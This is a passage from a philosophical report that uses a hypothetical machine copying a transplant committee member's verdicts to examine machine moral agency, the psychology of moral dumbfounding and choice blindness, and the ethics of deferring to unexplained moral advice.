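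She also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them may escape blame for the harm they do. That is a good reason to describe Ruth's copy carefully, but it doesn't show that the copy isn't an agent, because a description can be true even if it helps guilty people avoid blame. And if the copy were an agent, the people behind it would still be guilty, just as a person who hires an assassin is still guilty of the killing.

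Semler's argument doesn't imply that today's copy is a moral agent. She says that cash machines and simple chatbots don't qualify, and the copy seems to belong in the same category. Its builders chose the relevant facts in advance, so it never has to identify them. It changes its verdict when those facts change, but it can't take account of anything else. If B told a nurse this morning that she no longer wanted a transplant, any committee member would stop, but the copy would still output "B". Véliz and Semler would agree that this copy isn't a moral agent, and would disagree only about some far more capable successor.

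### Whose values are they?

Suppose the builders made that successor. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that even a robot with every capacity needed for moral agency would not be morally responsible, because other people had installed its values. Similarly, if a neurosurgeon secretly replaced a woman's convictions overnight, we would hesitate to blame her for acting on the new ones. A designed robot would have values installed by others from the start. Ruth's copy is an extreme case, since its whole purpose is to have someone else's values.

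One objection is that people don't choose their first values either, so if getting values from others disqualified us, no one would be a moral agent. Ruth may favour patients with children because her mother raised four children alone and often talked about it. Hooker thinks engineers could likewise give a machine a culture or a personality, and reasons to go with it, without compromising its autonomy, because "nature and society do the same to us".

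So something else has to separate the copy from Ruth. One promising difference is that people meet many influences, which disagree. A girl who hears one thing at home and another at school has another view to compare with what her parents taught her. Another possible difference is that engineers choose a machine's values on purpose, while upbringing is mostly haphazard. This is less promising, because some parents plan their children's convictions in great detail, and we still hold those children responsible when they grow up.

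Véliz considers the same objection and says that what matters is whether an agent can alter its programming. A woman raised to be religious may come to feel dissatisfied and change the course of her life. Véliz thinks this takes sentience, because the feeling of dissatisfaction prompts the change. But people also abandon beliefs because they notice that two of them conflict, and it isn't clear that this requires any feeling. If it doesn't, the kind of agent Semler describes could do it too.

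Suppose Ruth trains a younger doctor, Daniel, to take her place on the committee. For the first few months he votes as she would, because everything he knows about these decisions came from her. Then he decides that she is too hard on former heavy drinkers and starts to vote differently. We would say that he now has a view of his own, and it might be better than hers. If the copy begins to favour former drinkers, however, the builders will record an error and adjust the weights until it stops. They will do this even if the copy is right about the drinkers, because its training corrects only for differences from Ruth's verdicts.

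Daniel's values came from Ruth as much as the copy's did, but unlike the copy, he can criticize what she taught him and keep only the parts he still thinks are right. He might think it all over and agree with her about every patient. His verdicts would then match hers perfectly and still be his own, so a perfect match doesn't prove that someone's values are borrowed.

The builders could, in principle, let a machine revise its weights in response to something other than Ruth's record, such as new medical evidence or complaints from patients. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, raises the question of whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Nightly retraining on Ruth's verdicts wouldn't make the copy much more autonomous, because every change would bring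 it closer to her. A machine that was free to revise its own values could come to disagree with Ruth, so anyone who wants a faithful copy has a reason not to give it that freedom.

### Acting well without being able to say why

Ruth's copy prints only a single letter, but that doesn't by itself rule it out as a moral agent, because people can act well without being able to say why. Still, we expect people to be able to explain what they do, and Moor's preferred test of a machine's ethical competence was to ask it for a justification.

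The philosopher Nomy Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up believing that helping a runaway slave is stealing from the owner, and he sets off to turn Jim in. When two men ask whether his companion is white or black, Huck says white, and they leave. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong and was too weak to do his duty.

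If anyone had asked Huck to justify the lie, he could have offered only reasons against it. Arpaly thinks he still deserves credit. During their time together, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and he lies for that reason, although he never turns it into a principle. In a passage that Véliz quotes, Arpaly says that people deserve praise for doing right when they act for the reasons that make the action right. On this view, Huck meets the condition because Jim's humanity is what makes it right to protect him.

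One could also read the scene as showing that Huck is merely soft-hearted and would have balked at handing over anyone, for any reason. Which reading is right depends on what would have changed his mind, and asking him wouldn't settle that. If he would have lied just as readily for a murderer, then his lie had little to do with Jim.

Similarly, if a stroke took away Ruth's speech and writing but left her able to read the profiles and point to one, the committee might need a new procedure for recording her vote. Nobody would think she had stopped being a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about how closely moral understanding is tied to explanation. Semler draws on Alison Hills, for whom moral understanding includes being able to explain a verdict in one's own words, but also cites Paulina Sliwa, who objects that this confuses understanding something with being able to articulate it. Huck's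 case supports Sliwa's objection. It also suggests that Hooker should count reasons we can sensibly attribute to an agent as well as those the agent gives, and he says something close to this himself.

So failing to give reasons does not disqualify the machine from being a moral agent, but it might be disqualified if reasons play no part in how it reaches its verdicts. The program that considered only working hours often reached Ruth's verdict, but never because of anything that made the verdict right. Similarly, if Huck had protected Jim because he misheard the question, he would have done the right thing, but not because of anything that made it right.

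The program that applies Ruth's five-year rule comes closer, because waiting time does determine its verdicts. But Ruth cares about waiting time because long waits on dialysis are dangerous. Suppose a new kind of dialysis made ten years as safe as one. Once Ruth read about it, she would stop giving priority to patients who had waited five years. The program would keep giving them priority until someone rewrote it, because it responds only to waiting time, which would no longer indicate the danger she cares about. To respond to her reason itself, a machine would have to process the news about dialysis and recognize that it is relevant to the verdict.

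Huck's case shows that an agent need not be able to state its reasons, but it leaves open what else an agent needs. Huck has a mind, cares about Jim, and can feel guilty, even if about the wrong thing. His case therefore does not show that a machine that reproduces moral verdicts would be an agent.

The hospital could have three copies of Ruth that score equally well. The first matches her verdicts using anything that predicts them, such as working hours. The second responds to her reasons and would change its verdicts if told about the new dialysis, but it prints only a letter. The third does the same and also accurately prints the considerations behind its verdict. Ruth's actual copy is like the first or slightly better. The table gives the answer for each machine on each account. Stating reasons makes a difference only on Hooker's account, mainly because it makes the machine's reasons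 easier to find.

| Is it a moral agent? | Matches outputs only | Responds to Ruth's reasons, silently | Responds to her reasons and states them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional account | Only if it can act unprompted and still learns | Only if it can act unprompted and change its own rules | Only if it can act unprompted and change its own rules |
| Reasons account | No | Probably, if tests can reveal its reasons | Yes, if the reasons are coherent |
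| Mental-states account | No | No for Véliz, unless it can feel; possibly for Semler, if it also has moral concepts and understanding | The same as for the silent machine |
| Origin account | No | Not while Ruth's record fixes its values | Not while Ruth's record fixes its values |

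## Do people have the justifications that the copy lacks?

Unlike her silent copy, Ruth can say why she chose B. That difference would matter much less if her explanation had nothing to do with how she chose. Some psychologists think people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and then look for reasons to support them. If so, most of Ruth's explanations are rationalisations, and a copy that prints only "B" leaves out nothing that helped produce her verdict.

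The best-known form of this view is the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *social intuitionist model*. In *The emotional dog and its rational tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that a moral judgment generally results from a quick, automatic evaluation, and that people usually construct their moral reasoning afterward. The model is "social" because it gives more weight to how people and their culture influence one another than to private reasoning.

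### Keeping a verdict after losing the reasons

The most cited evidence is an experiment on about thirty University of Virginia students, which Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described in a research report that was never peer reviewed. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* explains that the students judged three stories and responded to two requests. In one story, a man called Heinz could save his dying wife by stealing a drug, and the researchers expected students to weigh the pros and cons. The other two stories were about incest and cannibalism. The students were also asked to drink juice after someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign their souls over to the experimenter.

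The researchers wrote the incest story so that nobody is harmed. Julie and Mark, an adult sister and brother, have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When a student gave a reason why it was wrong, such as the danger of inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the detail that ruled it out. Only 20% of the students called the act OK at first. By the end 32% did, and the rest still thought it was wrong. Students were more likely than in Heinz's case to admit that they had no reasons, or to say only that it was "just wrong". The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons.

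If the students' verdicts had rested on the reasons they gave, rebutting those reasons should have changed more verdicts. Haidt and Björklund later described a second study, in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*. A distracting task made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts, as one would expect if the verdicts didn't depend on reasoning. The original manuscript did not include the data from this study. *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* (McHugh, 2018) reports four studies that used such distractions and found only weak evidence for this kind of explanation.

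### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how well people know their own moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

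The researchers then asked everyone to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the statements had changed. The original wording was on a lightly glued slip of paper, which had stuck to the back of the clipboard when the person turned the page, exposing the opposite wording underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to.

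People caught only 47% of the switches, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. About 69% of them accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued so clearly for a reversed position that three independent raters all placed them on that side. Indifference to the issues doesn't seem to explain this, since people missed nearly a third of the switches even when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the switches.

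Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. The first experiment on it is closer to Ruth's task because it used pairs. People picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and that some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had. If a clerk handed Ruth last week's form with A ticked instead of B, her actual choice, she might well explain why A's three dependents had come first.

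When someone defends the opposite of the answer they gave, the reason they offer cannot be what led them to their original answer. If people can defend a switched answer fluently, fluency is also poor evidence that their ordinary explanations are true. This is a problem for the hospital, which may have to ask Ruth why her verdicts changed before it knows whether the copy's verdicts should change too.

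But the people in the park may not have invented their reasons. Someone who opposes monitoring e-mail can still think that preventing terrorism counts in its favour. If Ruth defended the wrong form by citing A's dependents, she would be mistaken about which reason had decided her verdict, but she could still accept the reason she gave.

Hall and colleagues also point out that their result is a problem for Haidt's theory. If gut feelings produced people's moral opinions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them. They think that argument, even after the fact, plays a bigger part in moral judgment than theories based on feeling allow.

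### Did people lack reasons, or stop giving them?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the Virginia students had run out of reasons. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that Julie and Mark would keep the secret, but only 25 to the claim that the sex would not damage the relationship and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

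The researchers then conducted a version of the original interview with 28 students. Of these, 21 disapproved of what the siblings did, and none changed their verdict when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. They did withdraw most of their reasons, and the average fell from about two each to 0.3. Fifteen also said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. They looked dumbfounded, but when the interviewer asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

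The interviewer pointed out this inconsistency to 17 students, who all agreed that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Some couldn't explain why they had done it. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would follow. Several had also said that the siblings *could* have been hurt, which the interviewer's argument didn't address. Risking harm can be wrong even if no harm follows, as when a man drives home drunk and arrives safely.

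In a third study, 53 students gave their verdict on the siblings and, four weeks later, answered questions about their principles and whether they believed the story. Only 14 both accepted that nobody was harmed and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these had still said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK, and the researchers interviewed them. One man said he had only been reporting society's norm. One woman changed her verdict, and another gave up the principle about harm. The other man kept his verdict and could not, or would not, resolve the conflict, so by this strict count one of the 53 students was dumbfounded.

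Other researchers have found more dumbfounding. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, interviewed people about four scenarios and challenged their judgments. In 17% of cases, people admitted they had no reasons. In two later computer versions, the rates were 20% and 16%, rising to 32% and 24% when the researchers also counted written answers that only declared the act wrong. Royzman's group objects to counting such answers, because "incest is wrong" may itself be a person's principle.

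The two groups also disagree about when someone has a reason. McHugh found in a thesis that people did not reliably state the principles that supposedly guided them, or apply them consistently across contexts. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues say that Royzman's method wrongly excluded people from the count of the dumbfounded at a rate of 50%. They put the rate for their own method below 10%, and say that they still found dumbfounding with it.

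Even if Royzman's group is right that most people had reasons, those reasons may not have produced their verdicts. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from wrongness, so a student who already thinks the siblings did wrong may expect them to suffer for it. Their third study can't rule this out, because the students gave their verdicts weeks before anyone asked them about harm.

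Failing to state a reason also doesn't show that someone lacks one. In the 2023 research, 181 Indian participants judged four scenarios, and about half of them said at least once that an act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley drew this answer most often, at 26%, ahead of incest and cannibalism. An obvious reason not to push is that it kills the person. But the participants had just read several arguments for pushing, and perhaps they no longer thought this reason was good enough to offer.

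### Where intuitions come from

Taboos may be a special case. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people learn that incest is wrong mainly by hearing others call it wrong and then change the subject. Since nobody discusses the reasons, people have little to say when an interviewer asks for them.

Ruth's copy also learned from verdicts without the reasons for them. Ruth probably did not learn to judge kidney cases this way, because people discuss how to allocate kidneys. The members of the public whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed had plenty to say about dialysis, dependents and drinking. People's reactions to Julie and Mark therefore may not predict how often Ruth would be unable to give reasons.

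The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 that a quick intuition can be a trained response to real reasons. An experienced driver may slow down before she can say what caught her eye, because years of driving have taught her to react to signs of danger. Similarly, Ruth may feel uneasy about giving a kidney to a patient whose profile resembles those of several people who lost their transplants. If she then gives the committee some other reason, her explanation is wrong, but her verdict was still a response to something that mattered.

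How far we should trust such an intuition depends on how it was trained. A driver usually finds out quickly when she has misjudged a bend. Ruth may learn how B did with the kidney, but she never sees how A would have done with it, so experience may not correct some of her mistakes.

### What a reason does after the verdict

Suppose the sceptics are right about Ruth, and she picked B only because he reminded her of her brother. When a colleague asks her why, she says that B has waited seven years. Her answer is a rationalisation, but it can still affect what happens next.

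Ruth's colleague can challenge her reason by arguing, for example, that seven years matters less for B than for most patients because B has done unusually well on dialysis. Ruth then has to defend the reason, find a better one or reconsider her choice. She also can't offer B's resemblance to her brother as a reason, because nobody on the committee would accept it. Having to justify her verdicts will not stop such influences, but it makes a verdict based only on them harder to defend.

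The colleague can also hold her to what she said. The following week, Ruth leans towards a father of two over a woman who has waited eight years, and the colleague reminds her of what she said about B. She can choose the woman, point to a relevant difference between the cases, or admit that waiting time didn't decide the first case. McHugh's finding that people apply their principles inconsistently suggests that Ruth wouldn't always notice the conflict herself, but someone else can notice it because she stated her reason aloud.

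People sometimes change their verdicts. One of the four students Royzman's group interviewed did so when she saw that her verdict conflicted with her principle. Even in the original dumbfounding study, the share who called the siblings' act OK rose by 12 percentage points, or about four students. These numbers are small, and some students may only have been giving in to the interviewer. Haidt's model allows for such changes, since giving reasons is one way people influence one another's intuitions.

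Stating a reason can also make a bad verdict harder to change. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that after a swap, people often like the option they had rejected more than they did before. Hall and colleagues suggest that people who defend a reversed opinion may be persuading themselves. Ruth could likewise convince herself that she had decided by waiting time, and become more confident in a choice she had made because of a face.

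A copy that gives no reasons cannot do any of this, good or bad. The colleague can say that "B" is the wrong answer, but he can't dispute the grounds for it, because nobody has stated any. The copy will apply the same weights next week, so in one sense it will be more consistent than Ruth. The colleague could alter the profiles and infer that waiting time usually decides its verdicts. That would help him predict the next one, but if the prediction failed, he could not accuse the copy of breaking a commitment. He also can't argue it into a different verdict, because its only input is two patient profiles, so he would have to persuade the builders to retrain it.

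Ruth's ability to give reasons matters only if someone asks for them. If her committee votes by secret ballot and never discusses its choices, the "B" on her slip is no more useful to her colleagues than the "B" on the copy's screen.

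## What does someone who relies on an unexplained verdict lose?

Amir, a young doctor, has just joined the transplant committee. While Ruth is away for a month, he votes with the help of the machine that copies her verdicts. Patient A has no dependents and has waited seven years, while Patient B has three dependents and has waited one. Amir would have picked B, but the machine prints "A". He knows that it usually matches Ruth and that Ruth is good at these decisions, so he votes for A and comes to believe that A should get the kidney. If asked why, he could only say that the machine picked A.

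Philosophers use the term *moral deference* for accepting a moral verdict because someone else holds it, without seeing why it is true. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He thinks there would be something wrong with relying on it, even if everyone knew its answers were true.

Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief. Amir could vote for A and stay undecided, just as a man who can't judge clothes might wear whichever shirt his wife recommends. Howell is concerned with belief, and thinks it matters whose values the verdict reflects. If Amir shares Ruth's values and only lacks her practice at weighing them, he is using her to work out what his own values imply. If he doesn't share them, he is adopting a value he never held, which Howell finds more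 troubling. Amir can't tell from the letter "A" which of these he is doing.

### Knowing that A comes first, but not why

Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that we have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts". Moral testimony is someone's word on a moral question. Hills accepts that it can give us knowledge, so if the copy is reliable enough, Amir may know that A should get the kidney. He still lacks *moral understanding*, which means grasping why a verdict is right well enough to apply those reasons to new cases.

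Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes this grasp as six abilities. Someone who understands why A should get the kidney can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can work out the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, and they can do both in similar but not identical cases. Suppose A should come first because long waits on dialysis are dangerous. Ruth could see that a patient who has waited only three years, but is deteriorating fast, may have the same claim. Amir might guess that waiting time decided the verdict, but he doesn't know what else would count in the same way.

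Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge later cases correctly and partly because it affects what credit they deserve. She cites Immanuel Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first acts in a morally worthy way, which means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Amir has better motives than the self-interested shopkeeper, but on Hills's view his vote still isn't morally worthy, because he didn't choose A for any of the reasons that make it right.

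Howell rejects this argument. If a priest tells Sally that lying is wrong and she believes him, she can then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. Likewise, Amir might vote for A because A should have the kidney. But that reason doesn't mention any feature of A's situation, and anyone who thinks worthy actions must respond to such features will say it isn't enough to make his vote worthy.

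Hills accepts that some people may do better to rely on someone else's moral judgment. A temperate person has one glass of wine and stops, but someone who can't stop at one would be unwise to copy them. In the same way, people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. For them, relying on moral testimony is less than ideal but not unacceptable. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds, against her earlier argument, that even if testimony gives us only knowledge, we wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it. Amir, for example, didn't understand the case before he looked at the screen, so looking can't have made him lose his understanding of it.

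A year of looking at the pairs might give Amir some understanding. Hills compares understanding to know-how, which people acquire through practice, and someone who copies down letters gets very little practice. Ruth could help Amir by telling him that long waits are dangerous. He would still be taking her word for it, but he would have a reason to try out on the next pair. Much of what Amir loses therefore comes from the copy giving no reasons, and he would lose less by deferring to someone who gives them.

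### Can Amir's character be missing from his vote?

Howell doubts that people who defer lack only understanding. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel looks up basic judgments, such as whether causing needless pain is bad, and derives everything else from them. He can explain his verdicts as well as anyone, yet he seems to lack something. Howell contrasts him with Ursula, whom most of us would admire more. She has no theory and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and has fitting feelings about it.

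Howell argues that deference bypasses a person's character. A generous woman gives to others, wants to, and feels good about it afterward. These dispositions fit together and belong to her. Amir's vote for A shows that he cares about getting the answer right, which is a virtue, but not whether seven years on dialysis moves him.

This explanation also accounts for a case that distrust of machines does not. Suppose an illness wiped out Ruth's moral views and she began to follow her own copy. Howell notes that a man with amnesia should trust his old belief about his wife's name, but that it seems wrong for him to adopt his old view of abortion just because he once held it. Ruth would have no special reason to think her earlier self dishonest or incompetent, but she would lack any present connection between the copy's verdict and the rest of what she feels and believes.

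Hills replies that a belief taken on trust needn't stay isolated. Being told that helping the needy is right may be the first step towards caring about it. She adds that intuitions can be isolated too, since a person may "just see" that something is right and do nothing about it. Amir might look at A's file again after the vote, notice what seven years of dialysis has done to A, and start to care about that. The copy would have prompted the change, but Amir would have had to find the reason himself.

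### Why not treat it like chemistry?

If a chemist tells Amir that two drugs react badly together, he can believe it without knowing why. Philosophers disagree about why a moral verdict should be different. Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, tested people's reactions and confirmed that they treat moral and descriptive testimony differently.

Sarah McGrath sees the apparent oddness of moral deference as a puzzle for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them. If some of those facts were hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring about science or geography. She explains the difference partly by how we identify experts. We can often check a chemist's predictions against experimental results, but we have to use our own moral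 judgment to check someone else's, because we have no separate access to the right answers.

However reliably the copy has matched Ruth's verdicts, the hospital can use only its own moral judgment to decide whether those verdicts are right.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) objects that the missing check can't explain what is wrong with deferring. Amir can't independently check his own moral judgment either, so the lack of a check gives him no reason to prefer his judgment to Ruth's. We also trust other people's eyesight and arithmetic, although we can test them only against our own or someone else's. Howell adds that a person can test an adviser on questions the person can already answer, then trust the adviser on harder ones. Amir could do this with Ruth, but it would be riskier with the copy, which may have matched her on the easy pairs by relying on working hours or some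 other fact that she ignores.

### Deferring to avoid wronging a patient

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues from the risk of doing wrong. *Moral Deference*, which sets out the same argument, says that people ought to minimise that risk, other things being equal. If an expert is more likely than Amir to be right, deferring may be admirable and even required. Amir's wish to work out the answer himself would be a poor excuse for giving the kidney to the wrong patient.

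Suppose the copy matches Ruth on 90% of pairs, Ruth is right on 90%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The copy is then right on 82% of pairs: the 81% where it matches her and she is right, plus the 1% where it differs from her and she is wrong. If Amir alone would be right 75% of the time, following the copy would lead him to make about seven fewer wrong decisions per hundred patients, which is a strong reason to follow it.

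But the advantage comes entirely from pairs on which Amir and the copy disagree. If their errors are independent too, they disagree on 34 of every 100 pairs, and the copy is right on 20.5 of those, or about 60%. So the "A" that surprised Amir is much less reliable than the copy's verdicts are overall, though it is still more likely to be right than his own choice if he has nothing else to go on. If he knew why the copy had printed "A", he could try to tell whether it reflected something he had missed or a mistake by the copy, so without the reason he loses accuracy as well as understanding.

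Enoch's argument allows for this because it applies only when other things are equal. *Moral Deference* also suggests why deferring seems "fishy" even when justified. Moral judgments often come with emotions, which respond more to the particular thing that is good or bad, such as A's suffering, than to the bare fact that something is bad. The unease extends to opaque evidence in general, meaning evidence that supports a verdict without showing what makes it right, and a single letter on a screen is an extreme example.

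### When asking for help is sensible

Sliwa thinks moral testimony poses no special problem. People rely on it whenever they take moral advice. She describes a couple who want to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding but worry that this would be unfair. They ask a friend, because they stand to gain and don't trust their own judgment. Other people ask for advice because someone else is more skilled at moral judgment. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, where a doctor has to see many images before she can tell disease from harmless blotches. Amir might have both reasons to consult Ruth, if he is partial to parents and has judged only a dozen cases.

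Sliwa argues that in the examples that make moral deference look bad, something other than the deference is wrong. In one, a man sees a child drowning and telephones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save her. His ignorance is appalling, but given that ignorance, he is right to call. In another, a woman asks a friend whether eating meat is wrong. Thoughtful people disagree about that, so one friend's word can't settle it, just as one expert's word can't authenticate a disputed Monet. In a third, a woman always asks her mother what to do so that she can blame her mother afterwards.

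The second of these is the most serious problem for Amir. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed disagreed about drinking, crimes and dependents, and a copy of a different committee member might have printed "B". When sensible people disagree like this, Amir would do better to find out why.

Sliwa also expects people to examine the testimony they receive. If a trusted doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient shouldn't just believe him. Asking "What makes you think so?" is an easy way to find out whether an adviser has misunderstood the question, is joking, or hasn't thought about it. Suppose someone entered A's wait as seven years when it was one. Ruth would say "because of the seven years", and Amir could correct her. The copy would print the same "A" without a reason, so Amir couldn't catch the mistake unless he checked the form.

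Sliwa's defence therefore supports Amir's relying on Ruth more than his relying on a copy of her that gives no reasons, though it does show that he wouldn't be acting badly just by deferring. Sliwa's later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list leaves out what people learn from their own experience. If so, being able to recite Ruth's explanation wouldn't give Amir everything he needs for moral understanding either.

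### The testimony gap

This report has so far treated the copy's "A" as a kind of testimony. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that a machine can testify. Their argument relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom's account of what it is to make a claim.

Brandom holds that asserting something means taking on commitments. Someone who claims that a wire is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. They also take responsibility for defending the claim if challenged. The commitments extend to action. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave doesn't understand what the words mean. When Ruth says that A should get the kidney, she commits herself to voting for A and to answering Amir if he asks why.

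Sparrow and Flenady then add the common view that machines cannot be held responsible for what they do. Their reasons for it concern the faces and bodies through which people express remorse, but the argument would also work with other reasons. If asserting requires responsibility and machines cannot have it, machines cannot assert anything. Their outputs are therefore not testimony and do not by themselves give anyone a reason to believe or do anything. These outputs can justify a belief or action only when one or more people accept responsibility for them, which Sparrow and Flenady call *vouching*.

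The gap would remain if the copy printed a paragraph of reasons, since it could not answer for those either. Limiting the copy to advice would not help. In the debate about autonomous weapons, Sparrow and Flenady agree with critics who say that a machine that only lists targets is no less troubling if soldiers routinely attack everything on the list. Likewise, Amir's signature on the form would mean little if he signed whatever the copy printed.

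One could object that Amir can rely on the copy the way a nurse relies on a thermometer. A thermometer asserts nothing and takes no responsibility, but a reading of 39 °C still gives the nurse good reason to think that a patient has a fever.

Sparrow and Flenady answer with Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. Anyone who knows the parrot is reliable can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as they can from a photocell. But their premise is only that the parrot squawked. When a person reports something red, we can also take what they said as a premise and hold them to what follows from it. An observer who relies on a machine's output is responsible for the resulting belief. Usually, they add, other people, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, have already vouched for the instrument, and we overlook how much we are trusting them.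 They concede that a machine's users may not need a full account of how it works if someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it over time and found it reliable.

That concession seems right, but it weakens the claim that outputs give no reasons by themselves. Smoke under a door gives Amir a reason to believe there is a fire, even though nobody vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that Amir accepts responsibility for his own inference, but he could do the same when he relies on the copy, which would easily close the gap. Their account of meaning is also open to dispute. They acknowledge that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever credit AI outputs with conceptual content. They argue that ChatGPT may lack the concept "red" because it cannot stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument has to rest on responsibility.

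The argument does show how little the copy's "A" supports. A thermometer reading tracks temperature, which is what the nurse wants to know, whereas the copy's "A" tracks only what Ruth would probably pick. The builders can vouch for that, and Ruth can vouch for her general competence, but nobody except Amir has claimed that A should get this kidney. If a colleague challenges him, "the machine said so" is at best an excuse, not a justification. Sparrow and Flenady take this distinction from the philosopher John McDowell. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never made, as the hospital would if it blamed Ruth for a verdict on a pair she had never seen.

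### A dilemma that belongs to someone

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) had already argued that moral advice from machines fails for a different reason. Sparrow imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. With aggressive treatment, the father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

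Sparrow finds Adam's thinking shallow, and contrasts him with a man who uses an app to work out mortgage interest and another who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Anyone competent could solve those men's problems for them, and if the advice was wrong, they could still tell themselves they had made a sensible choice. Adam can't hand over his problem in this way. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. There may be a right answer, but Adam has to decide what to do about his own father, and any remorse he feels will be for his own decision.

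Sparrow accepts that people can seek moral advice, but he thinks its value depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice, and speaks in full awareness of how serious it is, may "have something to say", even if the same words would be banal on a tea towel. This *moral authority* comes from the life a person has led and the way they speak, not from how often they are right. Machines have no such lives, so Sparrow thinks their advice can help only in the way a book's might, for instance by setting out the structure of a problem.

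Part of the trouble with Adam seems to be that he sleeps so well. He would look much less shallow if he consulted the app, thought about its answer for hours and accepted that the decision was his. *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes the story along these lines. In her version, a machine called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. He is distraught, time is short, and nobody knows his father better than he does. Adam turns to Hal because it knows him best, and he accepts that he will have to live with the outcome. Gogoshin thinks he deserves no moral criticism, and that Hal's advice may be sound because it reflects Adam's own values.

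Gogoshin's version shows that a person can consult a machine without evading responsibility. It is less clear that Hal can give Adam the information he needs. Adam is stuck because his values support both options, and a prediction of which one he would eventually choose doesn't show which one he should choose. Amir is also worse off than this Adam, because the copy predicts someone else's choices and so may reflect values that Amir would reject if he knew what they were.

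She also disputes the point about the tea towel. Someone might read a moral message on one, know nothing about who wrote it, and decide after some thought to live by it. That seems true, and it suggests that good advice sometimes doesn't need an authoritative speaker. But that reader has a sentence to think about, whereas Amir has only one letter and, unless he goes back to the files, can assess only its source.

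### Does a copy inherit Ruth's authority?

However, the source is a copy of someone who may well have moral authority. Suppose Ruth has spent twenty years with dialysis patients. She once turned down a man who died four months later, and she went to see his widow. When she says "A", Amir has a reason to listen beyond her score. The ethicists' app has no such person behind it, because it blends many people's opinions.

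If Ruth had left Amir a note about this pair, it would plausibly have carried her authority, because she would have considered the two patients and meant what she wrote. The copy's "A" is different because Ruth has never considered them. An actor who could guess her verdict nine times out of ten would not have her standing, even if he had learned to guess by studying all her past decisions. Ruth could formally authorise the copy to cast her vote, as a shareholder appoints a proxy. That would transfer a power that comes with her seat on the committee, but it wouldn't mean that she had thought about the verdict and was prepared to stand behind it.

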